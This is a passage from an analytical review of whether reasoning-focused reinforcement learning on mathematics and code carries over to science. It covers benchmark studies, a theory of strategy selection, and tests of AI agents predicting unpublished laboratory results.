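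In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same code problems, in an experiment that included no science test. Training raised the instruction-tuned version's score on MATH500 from 69.0% to 72.0% but lowered the base version's from 56.4% to 50.8%. From the base version's outputs, they found that the rigid structure of the code problems had made its answers to other questions inconsistent, so the scoring program often failed to extract them. They also report that testing a model with a different prompt template from the one used in training can severely lower its scores.

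### What the starting model had already learned

A raw base model has a lot to gain from any reasoning practice. It may learn to work in steps, finish its answer and check its arithmetic, and these habits help in most subjects. A model that has already learned them has less to gain. This could explain why Hu and colleagues found losses where others found gains. Their controlled experiment used a model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while most of the others used raw base models.

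Their survey offers some support. Seven of its 18 models started from versions of Qwen that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Five of the seven got worse out of domain, and the average change was −2.1 points. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the model gained 1.41 points out of domain.

They interpret this repeat differently. In each version of the experiment, including one with another training algorithm, the in-domain gain exceeded the out-of-domain change by about 5 points, and they take this steady gap as a sign that weak transfer is inherent to this kind of training. The gap does show that practice helps most in the domain practised. But it is the same size whether the other subjects get slightly worse or slightly better, so it doesn't show whether the training would help with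 chemistry. The Llama result doesn't show this either, because programming counts as out-of-domain for a model trained on mathematics, and the gain may have come from programming.

In the code experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the better-prepared model improved and the raw one got worse. Preparation therefore seems to have opposite effects. It leaves a model fewer habits to learn, but it also makes the model's answers more stable when training concentrates on one kind of problem. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strict the marking program is.

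### Does transfer grow with model size?

Larger models know more science to begin with, so better reasoning habits would have more to work on. The Qwen3 results fit this idea at first sight:

| Starting model | Experiment | Mathematics problems | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 10.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Yin and colleagues | 5,000 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
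| Qwen3-8B-Base | Yin and colleagues | 5,000 | 40.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues | 47,000 | 42.6 | 57.7 |

Leaving aside the first row, where unreadable answers probably dominate, the gain grows with model size, from nothing to 2.5 points and then to 15.1. But the largest model was also trained on more than nine times as many problems, with a different algorithm. The starting scores are also odd, because a base model with 14 billion parameters should know more than one with 4 billion, yet the three start within 3 points of each other. The larger models may have had more knowledge that their starting scores didn't reflect and that training could bring out. In that case, size would increase the apparent transfer even if the model hadn't learned to reason better about science.

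Within model families, the change in out-of-domain scores shows no steady trend with model size. In the survey by Hu and colleagues, DeepCoder's change went from +4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to −5.7 at 14 billion, and OREAL's went from +8.4 at 7 billion to about zero at 32 billion. Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 2.6 points at 3 billion, lost 23 or 39 at 7 billion (the paper gives both figures) and gained 24 at 14 billion. Such large swings in both directions seem to reflect changes in how the models presented their answers more than differences in model size.

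Cheng and colleagues tested models from two projects that had trained Qwen2.5 mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 37.6% on GPQA Diamond at 7 billion parameters and 55.7% at 32 billion, while SimpleRL scored 36.0% and 46.5%. At the larger size, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat the model that Cheng and colleagues had trained on all six domains, including science, which scored 50.6%. A model trained mainly on mathematics can therefore score well on science questions. Because the comparison gives no scores for the untrained models, it can't show how much of the rise with size came from training. Size alone doesn't predict the result, since the two mathematics-trained models with 32 billion parameters scored 9 points apart.

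### Pretraining coverage and similar reasoning

Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how much of a subject the model saw in pretraining. In their view, mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, so the model already has the relevant knowledge, and further training in any domain helps the model use it. Logic grids and program simulation are rarer, so the model has to learn those skills directly. Yang and colleagues offer a similar conjecture. Neither group measured how much text on each subject the Qwen models had seen. They inferred it from the same results they use it to explain.

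The hypothesis fits the finding that chat prompts can improve mathematics, but it explains other results less well. Medicine is not rare in pretraining text, yet medical and other knowledge-intensive benchmarks did not improve with training on mathematics or code. Cheng and colleagues also produced a result that coverage alone can't explain. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two versions of their mathematics problems, one of mixed difficulty and one mainly hard. The hard set raised the AIME score by 5.9 points but left HumanEval 9.2 points lower than the mixed set did. Pretraining was identical, so the choice of mathematics problems was enough to change programming performance.

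Some of the supposedly rare subjects may have failed to gain because of their answer formats. In zebra puzzles, one of the logic tests, the solver fills in a grid from clues about who owns or does what. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, three 7-billion-parameter models with no logic training scored 1% or less on these puzzles. Because the marking gave partial credit, a grid filled in at random should have scored higher. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base also began close to zero on zebra puzzles, at 0.27%. Training on code raised its score to 31.2%, nearly as high as training on logic puzzles did (34.6%). This gain in a "rare" skill after practice in another domain suggests that the model could already solve part of the puzzles and needed to learn how to write the solution down.

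Hu and colleagues propose that training carries over between tasks that call for similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had a language model solve 1,470 benchmark questions and a second model label each step with a category such as planning, setting up, calculating or checking. They compared how often each kind of step appeared in each domain, using a divergence that is zero when the proportions are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks.

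These distances agree with the strong transfer between mathematics and code, but less well with the other results. By this measure, mathematics is much closer to the knowledge-intensive tasks than code is, yet training on either one lowered scores on those tasks. The measure also gives the same distance in both directions, so it can't explain why Hu and colleagues found that training on knowledge-intensive questions helped with mathematics but training on mathematics did not help with knowledge-intensive questions. A simpler reading is that most mathematics problems supply all the facts a solver needs, while a medical question often depends on a fact that the model may not know. Better reasoning habits would then help more in mathematics, whichever subject the model learned them from.

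### What the tests count as science

That reading would also explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks. The losses come from a group of tests that includes medical exams and biomedical papers, while the gains come from GPQA and SuperGPQA, which include calculations in physics and engineering. Huan and colleagues saw the same split between GPQA Diamond and HeadQA. The published scores, like theirs, do not separate biology and chemistry from physics.

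A "science" question can have little to do with laboratory work, and a correct answer may prove little about a model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues give an example, picked at random from SuperGPQA, that lists a transistor's dimensions and material properties and asks for its current gain, with ten numerical options. Their 32-billion-parameter model used a wrong formula for one of the currents, made arithmetic errors and got a gain of almost exactly 1. It flagged the result as suspicious, then chose the closest option, 0.9779. The standard textbook formula does give about 0.978. The model therefore got full marks for a calculation that was wrong from an early step, because it could choose the option nearest to its result.

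All the models in these experiments are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they had relatively little practice. Each main run by Yin and colleagues scored about 61,000 responses, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Longer training could strengthen transfer by building more general habits, or weaken it by specialising the model. Hu and colleagues found signs of specialisation. The gap between mathematics and everything else widened during the first pass through their problems and then levelled off.

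The remaining limit is that these tests are all exams or puzzles, which more training and larger models would not change. No group asked its models to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody had run, or to find out why a real experiment had failed.

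## What carries over: ways of working, not missing facts

Reasoning training may change how a model approaches a problem more than what the model knows, which could reconcile many of these results. If so, practice on mathematics would help with a chemistry question when the model already has the relevant facts and needs to calculate carefully, but not when the question depends on a fact the model never learned. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, give the most explicit account of how this could work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they argue that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly changes which strategies a model chooses.

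### The same mathematics problems, opposite results

Two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, were trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. Each model produced about 1.6 million scored responses over 200 steps of GRPO. Both were then tested on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. On eight of those 14, including all three science tests, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

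| Test (% correct) | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Science (from SciKnowEval) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

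The changes on GPQA Diamond and HeadQA are small enough that they could be due to chance. A separate experiment in the same paper measured GPQA Diamond more precisely, with 1,024 responses to every question. Qwen's average rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, while Gemma's went from 39.0% to 38.6%. So mathematics training probably helped Qwen with these questions and made almost no difference to Gemma. Gemma had already been through instruction tuning and gained only 2 points on MATH500, compared with Qwen's 12, so it had less to carry over.

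The Qwen run nearly repeats the experiment by Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model and almost the same problems. Their gain on GPQA Diamond was three times as large, but their model also improved more in mathematics. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in their experiment and 54.3% here, an even larger difference, which supports the suspicion that unreadable answers caused most of their apparent gain in planning.

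Some of the losses came from changes in how the model responded rather than from forgotten facts. In one ToolUse question, a user wants five facts about axolotls, and the correct response is a single request to a lookup tool. Before training, Qwen wrote that request and stopped. After training, it wrote the same request but went on to invent further exchanges and repeat the request, so the marking program rejected the response.

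### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for changes in method by collecting 16 responses from Qwen before training and 16 after training for each of 240 questions in mathematics, programming and science. A language model described the main strategy of each response and grouped similar ones, and a second model checked the groups. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78), from 3.24 to 2.66.

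One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of 16 responses used binary search on a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

In 12.7% of its responses (487 of 3,840), the trained model used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies are not necessarily new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). In one of the paper's examples, the "absent" strategy was binary search, which the base model had used on other questions. A second set of 16 base-model responses to each question would show how many of these absences are due to chance.

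Sampling many attempts at each problem is another way to tell whether training gave a model new abilities or improved its choices among existing ones. On MATH500, training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved on a single attempt from 73.0% to 87.1%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 97.8% at least once and the trained model 96.6%. Training made successful approaches more common but didn't increase the share of problems that the model could solve at all. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Sampling alone can't show whether the base model already had the right strategies but used them too rarely to appear in 1,024 attempts, or whether training taught the model something new.

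### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

In the paper's theory, a model responds in two stages. It first picks a strategy from a fixed list, with probabilities that depend on the question. It then carries out that strategy and gets a right or wrong answer. Its chance of success is the sum, over all suitable strategies, of the chance of picking the strategy times the chance of carrying it out correctly.

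Training on mathematics favours strategies that solve mathematics problems. When the model later meets a different kind of task, the theory gives each strategy a score. It counts the training problems that the strategy can solve, weighting each problem by its similarity to the new task. After enough training, only the strategies with the highest score survive. If several tie, they all survive and keep their relative probabilities. The model's chance of success on the new task is then:

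success after training = (sum of *p* × *c* over surviving strategies that suit the task) ÷ (sum of *p* over all surviving strategies)

Here *p* is the probability that the base model picks a given strategy on this task, and *c* is the probability that it then carries out the strategy correctly.

Suppose a base model calculates with probability 0.2, enumerates the possibilities with probability 0.3 and recalls a similar case with probability 0.5. Calculation and enumeration can each solve every training problem, but recall can solve none, so training keeps only the first two. Dividing their probabilities by their total of 0.5 gives 0.4 for calculation and 0.6 for enumeration.

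| New task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Only calculation works; the model does it correctly 90% of the time | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Only recall works; the model does it correctly 90% of the time | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 |
| The key fact is unknown, so every strategy fails | 0 | 0 |

The model's success rate on the calculation task doubles because it no longer tries recall, not because it calculates better. For the same reason, it fails the recall task every time, even though it has lost no knowledge. In the last row, *c* is zero for every strategy, so changing their probabilities makes no difference. Training could help there only if one of the strategies could supply the missing fact, for example by deriving it from other facts.

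The theory makes strong assumptions. It treats the list of strategies as fixed, so a model can't invent a new one. It also assumes that the training problems don't interfere with each other and that the model can learn to solve all of them. Finally, it assumes that training runs until the model stops changing, with almost no penalty for drifting from the base model. Real runs stop earlier, so an unhelpful strategy would become rarer without disappearing.

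The most important assumption is that practice on mathematics leaves *c*, how well the model carries out a strategy, unchanged on the new task. The theory can show that a change of strategy is enough to produce both gains and losses, but it can't show that nothing else changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also didn't measure the similarity between mathematics and science problems or use it to predict scores in advance. Without that measurement, the theory could fit almost any mixture of gains and losses.

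It offers a reason why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes more forgetting. RL can strengthen any strategy that works in training, whereas SFT strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. After SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 outside benchmarks and Gemma on all 14. Not all of this decline was forgetting, however. Both models scored 0.0% on the Science test, which suggests unfinished or unreadable answers more than lost knowledge.

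### Using code outside mathematics

Writing a short program to do the arithmetic is a way of working that could help in any quantitative subject. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects.

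| WebInstruct (% correct) | No code tool | Code tool, no training | Code tool, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 60.4 | 52.3 | 73.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 68.5 | 61.9 | 82.3 |

Access to the tool made the untrained models worse, but training on mathematics more than reversed the loss. The benefit extended to biology, where the score after training reached 80.8%. On GPQA, the gains over the models without the tool were smaller, at 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.8 for the larger one.

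Much of what carried over may have been the correct format for tool calls. Half the reward was for format, and during training from a base model the share of correctly formatted tool calls rose from 30% to 100%. When Chen and colleagues removed the two-part reward, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 37.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, compared with 3.2% for the original model. But it scored only 60.2% on WebInstruct, no better than the original model scored without the tool, so learning mathematics was evidently not enough to produce the wider gain.

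One of the paper's chemistry examples shows how a method can carry over without the knowledge needed to use it properly. The question gives the starting pressures of three gases in torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060, and asks for a final pressure. The model's code solves the equation using the pressures in torr, but chemists usually define such constants for pressures in atmospheres or bars. If this question follows that convention, the reaction runs in the opposite direction, and the requested pressure rises instead of falling. In that case, running the code would not reveal the mistake, because the code would correctly solve the wrong equation.

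### Drug-discovery agents and the expert's method

*Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (Akyürek, Tu and colleagues, June 2026) tested three coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and query databases on their own. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted 66 tasks with known answers, such as finding a molecule's charge in a published crystal structure. At least one agent solved each of 43 tasks, and none solved the other 23.

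The researchers then repeated some of those 23 tasks with an expert's method in the instructions. The method listed the steps, databases and filters but gave no answers or intermediate values. More than half of the repeated tasks became solvable, though the researchers don't report how many they repeated. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the agents had enough knowledge and could carry out each step, but often failed to plan a long series of steps and keep to it.

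In one task, the agents had to find the gene with the most harmful variants linked to melanoma. All three first limited their search to melanoma, but then counted each gene's harmful variants across all diseases. They chose genes with many variants linked to other conditions, such as BRCA2 and PTEN, instead of CDKN2A. The agents had the right data and could count, so the mistake seems to be in their method.

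In terms of the two-stage theory, the agents carried out strategies well but chose them badly. But an expert's method also contains knowledge. When the agent built on Claude looked up the charge of one drug molecule, it used a reference entry for the molecule's neutral form and answered 0. The crystal structure records a charge of −1 for the molecule in the protein. Telling the agent which record to use would fix its method by giving it a fact about structural biology. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this error to a misunderstanding of structural biology, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the agents had enough domain knowledge.

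A second attempt without the method might also have solved some of the tasks, so a fair comparison would repeat the tasks with and without it. The agents could also look up most of the facts they needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that lacks a fact and can't look it up.

All three models can write and run code well, but the planning this requires carried over better to some kinds of tasks than to others. At least one agent solved 28 of the 35 tasks on molecular structure and properties, which often come down to one calculation. At least one agent solved only 6 of the 13 tasks that required a series of database searches.

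### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

OpenAI's results for o1 were an early sign that reasoning training helps some sciences more than others. In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by 33.3 points in physics, 24.5 in chemistry and 7.6 in biology. When the models were scored on their most common answer out of 64 attempts, which reduces the effect of luck, the leads were 25.6, 22.6 and 5.2 points. This fits the idea that the training mostly improved calculation and careful working, though OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to rule out other differences between them.

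*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) attempts to measure knowledge and reasoning directly. It divides a model's written reasoning into steps and scores each step in two ways. The Knowledge Index is the percentage of steps whose factual claims agree with medical textbooks, as judged by GPT-4o. Information gain is how much a step raises the probability that another language model assigns to the correct answer, so a step can score well on it despite containing a factual error.

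The experiment gave the same medical training to Qwen2.5-7B and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy (%) | Knowledge Index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 52.8 | 63.4 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, then RL | 60.0 | 64.2 | 2.35 |
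| R1-imitating Qwen | SFT | 38.1 | 56.5 | 2.25 |
| R1-imitating Qwen | SFT, then RL | 31.5 | 54.3 | 2.31 |

The R1-imitating model did much worse on the tests. Its Knowledge Index was 7 to 10 points lower than the other model's, but its information gain was almost as high. It seems to have reasoned about as well but with worse medical knowledge, and its practice in mathematics and code did not make up for that.

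The comparison has a weakness, because DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter imitation model may have started with less medical knowledge before DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1. It was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematics in pretraining. The average information gain also depends heavily on one test, MedMCQA, where the values are around 9, compared with less than 2 on the other four.

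### Does reasoning help a model remember?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found evidence that reasoning training helps a model retrieve facts, which would mean that ways of working can't be cleanly separated from knowledge. They combined ten science benchmarks and trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in mathematics, in science and engineering, or in both. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's score from 37.1% to 42.0% and Llama's from 31.3% to 35.5%, slightly more than training on science and engineering alone did for either model. Some of the benchmarks contain a lot of calculation, which favours the mathematics training.

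They then had DeepSeek-R1 extract individual facts from other models' reasoning and added these facts to the questions. Ordinary models given the facts beat reasoning-trained versions without them by 10% or more. Reasoning-trained models also improved when given the facts. Both kinds of model were therefore held back by knowledge they lacked or failed to retrieve. The added facts may also have helped by hinting at how to solve each question, because they included facts that a strong model had used to answer it.

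In another comparison, researchers gave a base model the facts produced by its reasoning-trained version. The base model improved even when it had already learned those facts. Apparently, it had not produced them unprompted, and reasoning training had made the relevant ones more likely to appear.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning can help a model answer a factual question that needs no logical steps. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words mean. Writing down related facts can also lead the model to the one it needs. This conflicts with the toy example, in which mathematics training removes recall. Mathematics problems often require remembering a theorem or formula, so training on them could strengthen recall as well as calculation.

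The objection is correct about facts that a model has stored, but not about facts it lacks. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated stored facts from missing ones using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to that fact and had it complete the text without reasoning. They then tested recall with four questions, two of which reversed the direction of the fact, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

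The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall without it. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. A model can therefore score low on science questions even when it has stored much of the relevant knowledge, and reasoning training could help it recall that knowledge. Models may have stored a smaller share of specialised laboratory results, because many experimental findings appear in only a few papers, whereas Wikipedia is a standard source of pretraining text.

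Reasoning also led to some correct answers about facts the models did not seem to have stored, though less often. Calderon and colleagues suggest the models may have made educated guesses, inferred the answers from other facts, or stored facts that the test failed to detect. Of these, only inference would let a model reliably work out something it had never learned, and only if the facts it has are enough to determine the answer.

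## Which scientific facts can be reasoned out, and which must be measured

A fact is derivable if it follows, exactly or nearly, from general principles and the information given, and it must be measured if general principles don't determine it and only an experiment can. Most of what experimental biologists and chemists want to know falls somewhere between the two.

### From mass balance to chromosome counts

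Some facts can be worked out exactly from known ones, without a new measurement. If 16 grams of methane burn completely in 64 grams of oxygen and produce 44 grams of carbon dioxide, the other product, water, must weigh 36 grams, because burning neither creates nor destroys atoms. Practice on mathematics should help most with facts of this kind.

Other facts follow approximately from a known pattern. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gallium, whose atomic weight and density Mendeleev predicted from his periodic table before anyone had isolated it. He expected an atomic weight of about 68, and the measured value is 69.7. But the same method can fail badly for another property. Averaging the melting points of aluminium and indium, the elements above and below gallium in the table, gives about 410 °C, but gallium melts at 30 °C, an exception that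 can't be foreseen from the pattern.

Simulation can give only approximate answers to some questions. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons in a molecule, so most of chemistry can in principle be derived from them, but computers can solve them exactly only for very small systems. For larger systems, computers use approximations, whose errors can exceed the difference a chemist cares about, such as the gap in yield between two catalysts. The equations also don't determine which property to simulate, so a chemist has to choose one.

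Evolution fixed many biological facts that could have turned out otherwise. Human cells have 46 chromosomes and chimpanzee cells have 48, and no principle of chemistry requires either number. Biologists believed for decades that humans also had 48, until better microscope slides allowed an accurate count in 1956. More careful reasoning would not have corrected the mistake. Other facts are hard to derive because they have too many interacting causes. Whether a cell culture thrives depends on the cells, the growth medium, the temperature and how it is handled, and a small change in one can alter the effect of another.

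More facts can be reasoned out as measurements accumulate. Once chemists have measured a property in ten similar compounds, they can often estimate it quite well for an eleventh. A model may therefore be able to derive a given fact only if it has read the right papers.

### Ranking battery solvents

A battery's electrolyte is a salt dissolved in a liquid, and it conducts electricity because the salt splits into charged ions that can move. The conductivity depends on how many ions are free and how easily they move. Ions move more slowly through a thicker liquid, so to a first approximation:

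conductivity ∝ number of free ions ÷ viscosity

A polar solvent weakens the attraction between positive and negative ions, which leaves more of them free. Chemists measure this effect by the dielectric constant. Approximate textbook values for three common solvents show how far these two properties go:

| Solvent | Viscosity (mPa·s) | Dielectric constant |
|---|---|---|
| Acetonitrile | 0.34 | 36 |
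| Dimethyl carbonate | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| Propylene carbonate | 2.5 | 65 |

Acetonitrile should conduct best, because it is the thinnest of the three and still polar enough to keep many ions apart. Dimethyl carbonate and propylene carbonate are harder to order. Ions move about four times as easily in dimethyl carbonate, but attract each other about 21 times as strongly. Dimethyl carbonate conducts better than propylene carbonate only if it has more than about 24% as many free ions (0.59 ÷ 2.5), and the table doesn't show whether it does. The dissolved salt also thickens the liquid, and some ions travel in clusters or drag solvent molecules along. To settle the order, a chemist would look up measurements of similar solutions, run a detailed simulation, or measure the conductivity.

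Tu and colleagues gave AI agents a larger version of this problem. A laboratory had dissolved the same lithium salt at the same concentration in ten solvents and measured each solution at 25 °C, without publishing the results. The agents received the names and structures of the solvents and had to rank the solutions by conductivity. The score was the Spearman rank correlation, which for *n* items without ties is:

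ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If an agent ranks ten solutions correctly except for swapping four pairs of neighbours, the squared differences add up to 8 and the score is 0.95. All thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95, so they got the order almost entirely right.

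The agents did far worse at predicting the electrochemical window of eight of these electrolytes, which is the range of voltages a solution withstands before it starts to break down at the electrodes. The scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07, with an average of −0.35. A calculation can estimate how readily an isolated solvent molecule gains or loses an electron, but the measured window also depends on the salt, the electrode's surface, traces of impurities and whatever builds up on the electrode. These complications probably explain much of the failure. However, both results come from one small set of solutions. Agents that reason alike also tend to succeed or fail together, so thirteen matching scores are weaker evidence than thirteen independent tests.

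### A benchmark of hidden laboratory results

The solvent rankings are two of the 116 tasks in the Science Prediction Universe. Tu and colleagues built 100 public tasks from 85 papers that Nature Portfolio journals published between January 2025 and August 2026. The other 16 are private and come from unpublished experiments. The tasks cover chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and half involve 16 or fewer experiments. In each task, the agent reads how the experiments were done and predicts how they rank on a measured result, such as a reaction's yield or a material's strength.

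An agent had up to eight hours per task, with web access, a graphics processor and any software it chose to install. The rules forbade it to look up the source study or the results of closely similar experiments. The measured values were in a separate container that the agent could not access.

Tu and colleagues tested thirteen configurations, each a combination of a model, a reasoning effort and the software that runs it. Because some configurations did not complete every task, they adjusted the public averages for the difficulty of the tasks each one completed. The table gives six of the thirteen:

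| Configuration | Public tasks scored | Public mean | Private tasks scored | Private mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 3 | 0.420 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 12 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 14 | 0.405 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 12 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 16 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 15 | 0.392 |

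Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest public score of the thirteen and Qwen3.8-Max the lowest. Expressed as pairs of experiments, these correlations mean that the median run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and even Opus 5.5 got about three pairs in ten wrong. An agent's top-ranked experiment was actually the highest between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 16% for a random choice. A chemist could use such a ranking to decide which experiments to run first, but would still need to measure the results.

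The private tasks give the best evidence that the agents were making inferences. Public results might have reached a model through its training data or a web search, and in 42% of the reports on public tasks, agents disclosed that they recalled some results, as the rules required. The private results were unpublished, yet twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked them significantly better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had only two scored tasks. An agent can still draw on published work about related materials, as human chemists do when they predict new results, but this requires working out which earlier findings apply.

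The agents' scores varied greatly among the private tasks. In three sets of experiments on reaction conditions, they averaged 0.62, 0.49 and 0.17. On eight tasks about engineered antibody fragments, five averages fell between 0.33 and 0.49, and the other three were at or below zero. The 16 tasks come from only four series of experiments, which limits how far the result generalises. Qwen3.8-Max came last on the public tasks but had one of the higher private averages. No two configurations differed detectably, so we can't tell from these tasks which model predicts best.

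The public averages depend on how Tu and colleagues selected the tasks. They left out series in which the result simply rises or falls with one condition, and groups of nearly equal values. They then chose 71 of the 100 tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs. A score of 0.478 therefore doesn't measure how predictable experiments are in general, and the selection may have put GPT-6 Astra at a disadvantage.

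Refusals also make the models harder to compare. Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the public tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 69, because their provider's safety classifier flagged the tasks as a possible biological risk. Both refused every medicine task. More than half of the tasks that Opus 5.5 completed were in materials science, so its lead is weak evidence of how well it does in biology. Opus 5.5 still came first on the 28 tasks that all thirteen configurations completed, but 20 of those were in materials science.

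Finally, the main results use one run per task. When Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort five more times on 29 tasks, its score on a single task typically varied by about 0.15. They simulated repeating the whole benchmark with that much variation. The six highest-scoring configurations stayed above the other seven in 98.6% of the simulations, but the exact order recurred in only 0.1%, so the gap between the two groups is much better established than any ranking within them.

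### More time without better predictions

Comparing GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort tests whether more thinking improves experimental prediction. At maximum effort, the model took a median of 4.8 times as long on the same task, and the average cost of a run rose from about $10 to $66. Its score was 0.022 lower. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score is -0.074 to +0.031, so a large improvement is unlikely.

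At maximum effort, the model usually wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through a run, and that ranking was about as accurate as the one it submitted. Its later swaps of two experiments corrected mistakes no more often than random swaps of the same size would have. Across all thirteen configurations, 317 runs revised a complete first ranking, and the average change in score was 0.001.

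Extra time usually helps an agent much more in programming, where it can run tests, find a fault and fix it. In these tasks, the agent could not tell whether a revision had helped. It could check that a calculation ran correctly, but not whether the calculated quantity determined the result. The lack of a verifier therefore limits a model after training much as it limits training itself.

This comparison covers only one model, and it can't show whether some reasoning is better than none, because medium effort already included reasoning, web searches and computation for a median of about 16 minutes. A better model may also use its time better. Average scores on public tasks differed by up to 0.25 between configurations, far more than between the two effort settings.

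Long calculations sometimes accompanied excellent predictions. In one task, agents had to rank a strain sensor's response at four temperatures. Opus 5.5 spent 7.4 hours modelling the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978, while ten of the other configurations assumed a steady trend with temperature and scored 0.222 or −0.222. But Opus 5.5 reported that three of the temperatures were nearly tied and that its confidence was low, so luck may have helped. On a medical task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat every other configuration in under 15 minutes. It ranked eleven cell lines after drug treatment by whether they carried the mutation that the drug targets.

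### Calculating the wrong quantity

Agents often failed because they chose the wrong quantity to calculate. One task asked them to rank eight fluorescent boron compounds by the share of absorbed light that each one emits again. That share depends on two competing rates:

efficiency = emission rate ÷ (emission rate + rate of energy loss)

A compound with an emission rate of 1 and a loss rate of 3 has an efficiency of 25%. If the emission rate doubles but the loss rate rises to 18, the efficiency falls to 10%. All thirteen configurations spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum-chemical calculations for this task. The five that ranked the compounds mainly by how they lose energy scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four that relied mainly on emission strength scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Most of these agents could run the software, and their scores differed because they chose different strategies.

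The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. On an average public task, the rankings from two configurations correlated with each other at 0.52 but with the measurements at only 0.33. If their errors were independent, the two rankings would correlate with each other at only about 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33). In one cancer task, the rankings from eleven configurations correlated with each other at 0.90 but averaged only 0.27 against the measurements. Agreement among models is therefore a poor check on a prediction. Averaging their rankings improves a little on a typical single ranking, by 0.081, because it cancels the errors they do not share.

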